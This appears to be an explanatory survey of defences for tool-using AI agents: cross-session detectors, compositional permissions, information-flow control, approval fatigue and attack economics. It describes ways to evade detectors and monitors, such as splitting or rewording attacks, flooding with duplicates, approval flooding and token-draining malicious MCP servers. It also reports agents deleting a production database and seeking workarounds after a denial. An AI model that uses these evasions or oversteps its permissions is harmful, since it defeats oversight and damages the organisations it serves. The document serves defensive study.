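An attacker can split the work so that no single session contains a harmful sequence. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three ways of detecting such attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the model judged each session separately. In the second, it received all the users' messages from every session in one long log. The third kept only the 50 messages that a ranking method scored as most suspicious.

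The test had 26 attacks, each in two versions. For the second, a stronger model reworded sessions that the first detector had flagged. It presented them as authorized work but kept details such as web addresses and file paths.

| What the detector read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
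| One log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 most suspicious messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Having the model read all the logs didn't help, although they easily fit in its context window. Six of the reworded attacks still contained a session that looked suspicious by itself, but the model missed it among dozens of ordinary ones. Combining logs also creates a new risk, because harmless fragments from different sessions can form a prompt injection against the detector.

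Duplicate messages can push other evidence off a short list of suspicious messages. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) demonstrated this by flooding a similar detector with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, the share of attacks it caught fell from 59% to 43%.

Their own detector, Magnet, instead records what each user has obtained. Experts first break a harmful goal into parts. A phishing attack, for instance, might need a copied login page and a convincing email. Magnet lists each part the agent has produced for a user and raises an alert when the user has enough of them. As in a reachability check, the list only grows, so repeated or harmless sessions can't remove anything from it.

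On 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. About 95% of the alerts from both methods were correct, but the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use, so that share would be much lower where attacks are rare. Because Magnet's list never shrinks, every mistake stays on it, and a harmless user could trigger an alert after enough sessions. An attacker can avoid Magnet by using several accounts or pursuing a goal that the experts haven't broken down.

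The sessions may also belong to different agents. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes an attacker who sends related injections to a company's independent agents over time. One agent's guardrail flags a suspicious call, limits the session and closes the case without linking it to similar events at other agents. The proposed remedy is a second detector that ranks these sessions by how likely they are to come from the same attacker. It relies on the agents' guardrails to judge whether each session is unsafe.

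### Alerts that come too late

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a startup's production database during what should have been a routine migration. Felicia and colleagues cite this case to explain why timing matters. Their measure counts an alert as timely even if it comes three steps after the first harmful step. An alert that late may still stop someone from installing a backdoor, but it doesn't restore a deleted database or recall a sent email.

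Detectors that work from finished logs can't prevent the harm, but DriftNet and NeuroTaint can still show where an attack entered and which actions it affected. The owner then knows what to undo and which source to stop trusting. This also helps when the attacker has left instructions in the agent's memory that the agent hasn't yet followed.

A detector that checks calls in advance can stop an attack at its last step if the harm depends on that step. In the payroll example, an agent might send an outsider the encrypted backup on Monday and the password on Thursday. Blocking the second message keeps the payroll secret even though the first has already been sent. But if an attacker asks hundreds of harmless questions to piece together a company's structure, each answer reveals something the company can't take back. By the time the pattern is clear, blocking the next answer may protect very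 little.

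## Permissions that take combinations into account

Permissions can rule out a dangerous combination of tools before the agent starts, whereas a detector has to recognise an attack in progress. Permissions do this only if whoever grants them considers the tools together. Suppose a company approves a file reader because it can't send anything, then approves a web client because it can't read internal files. An agent with both tools can read a private file and post it on a public website.

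*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, a paper from Microsoft, adds a case in which no data leaves the company. A database tool handles confidential data under strict access controls. A planning tool has weaker controls because its developers expected it to handle only ordinary internal data. If an agent passes database results to the planning tool, that tool processes confidential data without the controls the data requires.

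### One policy for the whole session

The Microsoft team's remedy is the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which combines the policies of all the tools in a session into one. Each tool's policy has six parts:

- Security controls from a US government catalogue, each set to allow, restrict or deny
- The most sensitive data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted
- Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation
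- The direction in which the tool moves data, such as outwards or only internally
- The network zones where the tool may run
- The longest session it permits, which is 48 hours by default

Before the session starts, DSCC combines the policies of the requested tools in four steps:

1. It rejects policies that contradict each other, such as one that keeps data inside and one that permits use on the public internet.
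2. For each security control, it keeps the strictest setting that any tool has.
3. It gives the session the highest sensitivity level of any tool and keeps only the network zones that all the tools share. If the session is Confidential or higher, or any tool's data must stay inside, it rejects the session if another tool can send data out.
4. It checks the settings from step 2 against the data flows from step 3. For example, it rejects a session that could send Internal data out if any tool's policy denies such transfers.

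The file reader and the web client fail at step 3 because the file reader handles Confidential data and the web client can send data out.

Because the strictest setting always applies, adding a tool never loosens the combined policy. If one tool permits 48-hour sessions and another permits four-hour sessions, the session lasts at most four hours. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on what a new tool changes. However, the agent still gains the new tool's capabilities, so the stricter policy helps only if it describes that tool accurately.

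DSCC has to examine the whole set of tools because, as in the payroll example, checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose there are three network zones, A, B and C. Tool 1 may run in A or B, tool 2 in B or C, and tool 3 in A or C. Tools 1 and 2 can both run in B, tools 2 and 3 in C, and tools 1 and 3 in A. Each pair passes, but no zone permits all three tools, so DSCC rejects the set.

In DSCC's looser mode, step 4 as well as network zones can cause a failure that checking tools in pairs doesn't reveal, although the Microsoft team says only network zones can. Suppose one tool can send data out, another handles Internal data, and a third has a policy that denies sending non-public data out. Any two of these tools pass because one of the three conditions for failure is missing, but all three together fail.

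DSCC also monitors the data the agent actually opens during the session. Its taint state consists of a sensitivity level that can only rise and a ban on sending data out, which cannot be lifted once triggered. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then looks up employees' salaries. The lookup succeeds, but it raises the session to Confidential and triggers the ban. When the agent then tries to upload a file to the cloud, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session.

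### How much DSCC blocks

In the strict mode, every tool must have clearance for the session's highest sensitivity level. The looser mode lets a tool with lower clearance handle more sensitive data as long as the output keeps the data's sensitivity level and stays internal. The Microsoft team tried both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The catalogue had ten common company tools and 22 that resembled those of a commercial coding agent.

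| Combinations | Number | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The team acknowledges that these rates depend on how the catalogue distributes policies across the sensitivity levels. The rates are higher for triples because each triple contains three pairs, any of which can cause a rejection. Every triple of policies that DSCC blocked contains a pair that it also blocked. The test therefore has no case like the three network zones, and checking only pairs would have given the same results.

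Many of the blocked combinations are ordinary. In the strict mode, an agent that can read files can't also ask the user a question, because the catalogue rates file reading as Confidential and asking questions as Internal. It can't have a shell either, because the shell is Restricted.

The looser mode allows these combinations but divides the catalogue into two groups, and an agent can't have tools from both. Twelve policies cover tools that keep data inside, and three cover tools that send it out. A coding agent therefore can't both read project files and search the web. The email policy fits neither group, so an agent with the email tool can't have any other tool in the catalogue.

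The team counted combinations but didn't measure how many real attacks DSCC stops or how much useful work it blocks. It demonstrated the monitoring of opened data in only three scenarios. Under the catalogue's policies, the check at the start would already have rejected the salary example, because the database tool is Confidential and the upload tool sends data out. The check would also have rejected a harmless scenario in which an agent analyses public data and posts a summary to Slack. A company that relied only on the monitoring could allow the harmless session and still stop the upload.

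Neither check helps if a policy misdescribes a tool. The catalogue lists the shell as keeping data internal, but a real shell can reach the internet unless a sandbox prevents it. In the looser mode, an agent could read a private file and send it out with a shell command, and DSCC would treat both steps as internal.

The team argues that blocking legitimate work is a lesser mistake than allowing a leak, because people can notice the block and correct the policy, but they can't take back leaked data. This is reasonable as long as frustrated users don't turn the protection off.

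### Tracking who wrote the data

DSCC tracks how sensitive data is but not whether an attacker might have written it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that tracks both. Information-flow control uses taint labels to decide where data may go and what it may influence.

One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

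FIDES applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it.

If these rules were applied simply, an email assistant could no longer make a payment after reading an untrusted email, because the email might influence any of the model's later decisions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.

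Suppose the user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The main model calls a separate model, which has no tools, to write the summary. The main model then passes the variable containing the summary to the messaging tool without reading its contents. An attacker's instruction in one of the emails could distort the summary but couldn't change the recipient or trigger another tool call. This approach builds on the "Dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

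Sometimes the main model's next step depends on an email's content, such as whether it contains a meeting request that the user wants added to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions. The main model can also read the full text, but FIDES then bars it from taking consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Prompt injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its rules, and never with them. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

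| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data lets the agent do much of the work that the rules would otherwise prevent, except in travel, where the ordinary agent rarely broke the rules. FIDES's completion rate was still 16 to 46 percentage points lower than with no protection. Some of this loss comes from the model's mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Other tasks fail because FIDES blocks them by design. For instance, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

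The result of zero successful attacks depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and an attacker who can write to a source marked as trusted gets past the rules. FIDES also doesn't prevent someone from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions.

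### Fewer approvals with the same rules

When a call would break one of these rules, the agent can ask a person to approve it instead of abandoning the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents need approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals in total for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

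The team's own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and also tells the model about the rules so that it can account for them when planning. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate tool calls. But if the email also contains an attacker's instruction that the user overlooks, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too.

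### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. The main model writes a complete plan based only on the user's request. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against rules about where the call's data came from.

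For the email summary, the program would read three emails, have a separate model summarise them and send the result to the named colleague. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and no email can add one. The disadvantage is that the plan can't depend on what the agent discovers. Kolluri and colleagues point out that FIDES can choose to read hidden data and change its plan, while CaMeL can't.

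*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than marking outside text, repeating the user's request or removing unneeded tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the drop from this type of defence, including FIDES, at up to 30%. FIDES with GPT-4o had a larger drop on banking and Slack tasks, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the tasks and the model.

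CaMeL is also harder to add to an existing product because developers have to change how the agent works internally. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python is a poor choice for the plans because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where data can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### Permissions for one task

Least privilege means granting only the access that a task requires. An agent's login usually grants much more. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

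Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege to each request. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
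2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes access to the inbox and Slack, which takes effect only after approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent restricts messages to that account.
4. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

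Each time the model proposes new rules, a program called an SMT solver checks whether they would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If they would, Progent requires approval. Otherwise, it applies them automatically. An attacker who deceives the rule-writing model therefore can't give the agent more access without approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

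With GPT-4o and no defence, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of AgentDojo cases and 70.3% of cases in ASB, another benchmark of prompt injection. Progent lowered these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, the team approved every request for more access, so the solver gave no protection in these tests. The low rates reflect how well the language model wrote the rules. The first set of rules alone lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every request for more access, no attack succeeded.

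Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. In the example, it restricts who receives the Slack message but not its contents. If the task were to post a summary in a public channel, an attacker could get the agent to include private details from the inbox. Progent would allow the post because it checks each call against the rules without tracking where the text came from. FIDES could block it because not everyone in the channel is allowed to read the emails.

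### At most two of three properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule they can apply without special software. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The properties resemble Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also covers changes such as deletions and payments. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

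An email assistant could comply by giving up A and reading messages only from trusted senders, or by giving up B and working in a test account with no real data. It could also give up C by having a person check each draft or by writing only to trusted recipients. Meta applies the same reasoning to a research agent that browses the web without access to the user's accounts, and to a coding agent that can change internal systems but reads only material from known authors.

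Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For instance, the agent can search the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Meta reports no test results for the rule and says following it isn't enough to make an agent secure. Memory is a particular problem because the rule applies to single sessions. An agent with A and B could save an attacker's instructions as notes, then read them in a later session with B and C. The second session complies only if the developer treats the agent's own notes as untrustworthy input.

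### How carefully people review calls

Most of these designs ask a person when their rules can't settle a case. Recent data suggest that this person would let some harmful calls through, contrary to what Kolluri and colleagues assume.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported 93%. Most of the calls are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

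The share of testers who rejected it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic alternative. Even so, such a low rejection rate is a serious problem for any design that relies on a person to catch attacks.

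A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the permission prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

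An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approvals tied to the exact effect of a call. Harmless AgentDojo tasks needed only 0.75 prompts on average, and the agents completed all 97. But when an attacker flooded a simulated approver with requests, the attack always succeeded unless the system limited the number of requests. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of cases.

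Letting users set rules in advance may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access.

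People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked 39.6% (97 of 245). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases later. When asked about excessive actions, they approved two thirds of them. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

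These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was short. A user might also welcome some of the excessive actions. For example, everyone who set rules and saw a request to call the airport about a flight approved it.

### Why approving single calls misses a harmful sequence

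Even an attentive person can miss a compositional attack, because a permission prompt normally shows one call and not what earlier calls did. A prompt to run the converter script from the earlier example wouldn't show that a stranger wrote it. If people reject harmless-looking calls 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do with prompts overall, they would approve every call in an attack made of five such calls about 86% of the time.

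Rejecting a call may not end the attack. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another way to reach their goal after a denial. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than trust.

One alternative is to show people the whole sequence of actions as a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different solution rather than because they see a danger, but they seem to read the plans. Plan approval helps against attacks only if the harness holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does. Otherwise, an injected instruction can change what the agent does after the user has approved the plan.

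*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes tools that ask for approval once per session. This prevents fatigue, but a single approval covers every combination of calls that the session allows.

Another option is to have a language model review the calls. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The reviewer receives the user's messages and all the agent's calls, so it can connect a call that writes a script with a later call that runs it. It doesn't receive tool results or the agent's explanations, which prevents injected text from influencing it but also means it can't always determine where a call's arguments came from.

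In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. If its errors were independent, about 18% of harmless 50-call sessions would contain at least one such block. The agent can usually continue in another way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often offering only constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over.

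### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it can stop | What it blocks needlessly | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSCC | Non-public data leaving through a tool that its policy lists as outbound | Common combinations, such as reading files and searching the web | A central security team and the tools' developers |
| FIDES | Untrusted text causing consequential actions, and data reaching people who may not read it | Tasks that require following instructions in outside text | Whoever labels the data sources and sets each tool's policy |
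| CaMeL | Untrusted text changing the plan | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds | Developers, who also have to rebuild the agent |
| Progent | Calls that the task doesn't need | Little in tests with GPT-4o | A language model for each task, plus optional fixed rules |
| Rule of Two | The worst results of prompt injection | Unsupervised work that needs all three properties | The agent's developer |
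| Approval of each call | Calls that a person recognises as dangerous | Little, but it interrupts the user constantly | The user, one call at a time |

The rules need ongoing work because tools change. The Microsoft team wants developers to write the policies for their own tools because they know those tools best. But developers also have a reason to choose permissive settings that keep their tools working, so a central team would set minimum requirements and check the results. When DSCC blocks a session, it reports which policy was responsible, so the people affected know whom to ask for a change.

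The right design also depends on who the attacker might be. FIDES, CaMeL and Progent all assume the user is honest. In an earlier example, a user had an office agent email a confidential strategy document to a potential competitor. FIDES can be set to allow this, on the grounds that a trusted user must have intended it, and Progent would write rules that permit it. DSCC would refuse the combination no matter who requested it.

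None of these designs reliably stops a user from destroying the patent application through three ordinary requests. Compressing and deleting files requires no outside text and sends nothing out, and the attacker is the person who would approve each call. Progent's fixed rules partly help, because they let a company forbid permanent deletion in every task, and no rule written for a single task can override them. But the agent then can't do legitimate clean-up either, unless the company gives it a form of deletion that someone other than the user can undo.

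## What attack and defence cost

A company that can't stop every harmful sequence may still be able to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attacker makes k attempts, each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V. From the formula for repeated attempts, the attacker's expected profit is

V × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) − c × k

An attacker's first attempt makes money on average only if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of a success and c is the cost of the attempt. Each later attempt adds less, because an earlier one may already have succeeded, so more attempts don't help if the first isn't worth making.

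| Case | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Prize | Expected profit from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | $1 | $1,000 | $534 |
| Lower success rate | 0.05% | $1 | $1,000 | −$51 |
| Higher cost | 1% | $20 | $1,000 | −$1,366 |
| Smaller prize | 1% | $1 | $50 | −$68 |

Better models and detectors lower the success rate of attacks, while limits on permissions and spending reduce what a successful attack gains. Closing accounts after failed attacks makes failure more expensive. If each failure has a 10% chance of losing the attacker a $50 account, it costs an extra $5 on average.

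Raising the attacker's cost works poorly against someone who plants instructions in public content, because one web page can reach thousands of agents. If each agent that reads the page costs the attacker a tenth of a cent and a success is worth $100, the defender has to push the success rate below one in 100,000 to make the attack unprofitable. Limiting what a deceived agent can give away is more dependable. The profit calculation applies only to attackers who want money, and someone who wants to embarrass a company may be willing to lose money.

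### The price of finding a flaw

ChainFuzzer, the automated search for dangerous tool chains, used about 331,000 tokens per confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so finding one vulnerability costs between $1.32 (all input) and $6.62 (all output). An outsider can use only the 140 vulnerabilities that outside content triggered. Dividing the total cost among those gives $3.45 to $17.26 each.

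These figures probably leave out much of what the tested agents had to read. If an agent read 10,000 tokens for each of the 236,000 tool calls, that would add about $26 per vulnerability at the full input price. At the reduced price Anthropic charges for text the model has recently processed, $0.20 per million tokens, it would add $1.29.

The figures also leave out labour, and an hour of a skilled person's time probably costs more than all these tokens. Wu and colleagues point out that a flaw may be reproducible only with certain network rules, sandbox permissions and credentials. An attacker who finds a chain in a practice copy may therefore need more time to adapt it to the victim's system.

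### Break-even points for smart contracts

Researchers have measured the economics of automated search most directly on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, where a flaw can have immediate cash value. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes a system called A1 that looks for flaws and tests attacks on a copy of the blockchain. A1 reproduced 17 of 27 past attacks in a standard test set. The average cost per attempt ranged from a few cents to $3.59, depending on the model.

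Gervais and Zhou then considered what happens if attackers and defenders use the same scanner. Each scan costs c, a share ρ of contracts have a flaw worth V, and each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. The defenders are outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, called a bug bounty, worth a share b of V. The expected profits per scan are

Attacker: ρ × V / 2 − c

Defender: ρ × b × V / 2 − c

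If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is flawed and the bounty is 10% of a flaw's value, attackers break even when a flaw is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000. Stealing $100,000 would fund about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would fund about 3,300.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed 10% bounty. It applies to professional bounty hunters but not to a contract's owner, who avoids the full loss. An owner who scans before release also doesn't have to race anyone. Under the same assumptions, the owner's expected benefit is ρ × V − c, which breaks even at $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. The model leaves out the costs of hardware and checking reports, so the real thresholds are higher.

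Defenders do much worse if they wait. Gervais and Zhou used data on how long 19 past flaws stayed open to estimate how often A1, running OpenAI's o3-pro, would produce an attack before the real attacker did. They estimated 46.5% of cases if A1 started at once and 21.0% if it started a week later. The paper's abstract gives a steeper drop, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the higher range leaves out cases in which A1 fails to find an attack.

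In an October 2025 simulation, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $1.22 each, or $3,476 in total. The agent found two flaws worth $3,694 together, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw.

In terms of the profit formula, p × V was about $1.30 and c was $1.22, so the search barely made a profit. It would have lost money if the agent had missed either flaw. An attacker independently exploited one of the flaws four days after the agent found it, and took about $1,000. The other would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract's token was easier to sell.

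The margin has probably grown since then. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so an attacker can get about 3.4 times as many successful attacks for the same money. Most of the $3,476 went on contracts where the agent found nothing, so attackers can also save money by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have a flaw.

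The method of comparing p × V with c carries over to tool-using agents, as does the advantage of searching before release, but these dollar thresholds don't. For many contracts, anyone can read the code and balances and test an attack on a copy of the blockchain before launching it. A company's agent usually runs on private data, may behave differently each time, and may hold nothing that an attacker can easily sell. But a flaw in a popular agent can expose thousands of users, while a flaw in a contract is often worth only what that contract holds.

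### Repairs that work

Defenders also have to pay for repairs. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 real flaws with bounties of $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model found a flaw without hints in only 12.5% of cases. Given a description of the flaw, it repaired 90% and exploited 47.5%. Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%, though the researchers' own agents were about equally good at both. The models are old, but the results suggest that finding the flaw was the main obstacle for both sides.

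Repairs were much harder in *CyberChainBench* (2026), which tested newer models on smart contracts. The best model produced a working repair in only 21.3% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% passed the full test, because nearly all broke the contract for normal users. A repair like this saves the security team work but shifts the burden to everyone who uses the system.

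### The cost of running a defence

In the earlier example, a company has 100,000 sessions, ten attacks, and a monitor that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. If each attack costs the company $20,000, it loses $200,000 without a defence.

If the monitor re-reads a 50-call session at every call, it processes the 2.55 million tokens calculated earlier, of which 2.45 million are repeats. At Opus 5.5's prices, this costs about $0.89 with the discount for repeated text and $10.20 without it, not counting the monitor's own output. The token prices in the table are real, and the other figures are illustrative.

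| Cost | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $0.89 for each of 100,000 sessions | $89,000 |
| Reviewing false alerts | 1,000 alerts, 15 minutes each at $60 an hour | $15,000 |
| Blocked work | 1,000 harmless sessions at $20 each | $20,000 |
| Writing and updating rules | Fixed | $50,000 |
| Missed attacks | 5% of the original $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $184,000 |

With ten attacks, the defence saves the company $16,000. With five, it would cost $179,000 to deal with a $100,000 problem. Nearly all the spending goes on harmless sessions, so it hardly falls when there are fewer attacks.

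The company can save far more by monitoring only the sessions that need it. Suppose a reachability check shows that only one session in ten has a set of tools that could cause serious harm. Monitoring just those sessions cuts the first three costs by 90% and the total to $72,400. This works only if the check hasn't missed a dangerous combination.

Attackers can also drive up the cost of review. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models produce plausible but false security reports in seconds, while experts spend hours or days checking them. If a report costs ten cents to write and takes four hours to check at $100 an hour, each dollar the sender spends costs the recipient $4,000. Overworked reviewers may then miss a real report or accept a fix that contains a new flaw.

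### How much to spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect itself from a given loss. In one version of their model, a successful attack has probability v and costs L, and spending z on security lowers the probability to v × e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The company wants to minimise its total expected cost:

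z + v × L × e^(−az)

The best amount to spend is z = ln(a × v × L) / a, or nothing if a × v × L is 1 or less. With x = a × v × L, this amount is a fraction ln(x) / x of the original expected loss. That fraction is at most 1/e, or about 37%, reached when x = e. Gordon and Loeb proved the same upper limit for a second family of curves.

For an expected loss of $200,000, the limit is about $73,600. The company spends $174,000 on defence if it monitors every session, which is well above the limit, and $62,400 if it monitors only the risky ones. Spending below the limit can still be too much, because the best amount can be close to zero when measures are very effective or very ineffective.

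The result assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, that the company knows its likely loss and cares only about the average loss, and that attackers don't respond. The first assumption can fail for tool combinations. If five routes lead to the same leak, closing four may achieve little because attackers can still use the fifth. Suppose closing all five costs $100,000 and prevents nearly all of a $200,000 expected loss. The company should pay, even though $100,000 is half the expected loss, well over the 37% limit.

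Attackers also respond to defences. A defence that lowers an attacker's expected gain (p × V) just below the cost of the attack (c) can stop profit-seeking attacks altogether, so the last dollar spent on defence may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

### Attacks that run up the bill

Some attacks are designed to raise the defender's costs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary MCP servers into malicious ones by changing only the text the model reads. When the agent calls a server's tool, the server requests a progress number and a long, complete list of numbers, supposedly for calibration. It requests the list again if the agent abbreviates it, and requests another once the list is complete. The server returns the correct result only after several rounds.

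Among six models tested in a simulator, Mistral Large had the largest increase in output, from an average of 87 tokens per request to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 66 times. The agents still completed most of their tasks. Monitors for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since writing a list of numbers isn't unsafe in itself.

At Opus 5.5's output price, the 658-fold increase in tokens, from 87 to 57,255, raises the cost from less than a fifth of a cent to only $1.15. The multiple is so large mainly because the normal answer was so short. The slowdown may matter more to a company that runs its own models. The attacks took up 35% to 74% of the GPU memory reserved for ongoing conversations, and other users' requests ran at about half the normal speed.

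The increase was much smaller in a real agent. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put a similar trick into a skill for OpenClaw and measured the cost of requests at list prices. The table compares a normal request with the most aggressive version of the attack.

| Model | Normal request | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
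| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

OpenClaw gives the model a shell, so the agents could write a short script to produce the list instead of writing out every number. A normal request was also expensive, because the model had to read between 13,000 and 61,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and history. Most of the extra cost came from reading this material again at every step. During the strongest attack, Claude filled its context window and never returned the right answer, but its user still paid about a dollar.

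The attacker doesn't receive the money that the victim wastes, so this attack makes sense mainly as sabotage. The attacker only has to publish the malicious skill once, and if users ran it 10,000 times with Gemini, they would pay about $2,700 extra. Users might see the repeated calls in a chat window, but if the task runs on a schedule, they may not notice anything until the bill arrives.

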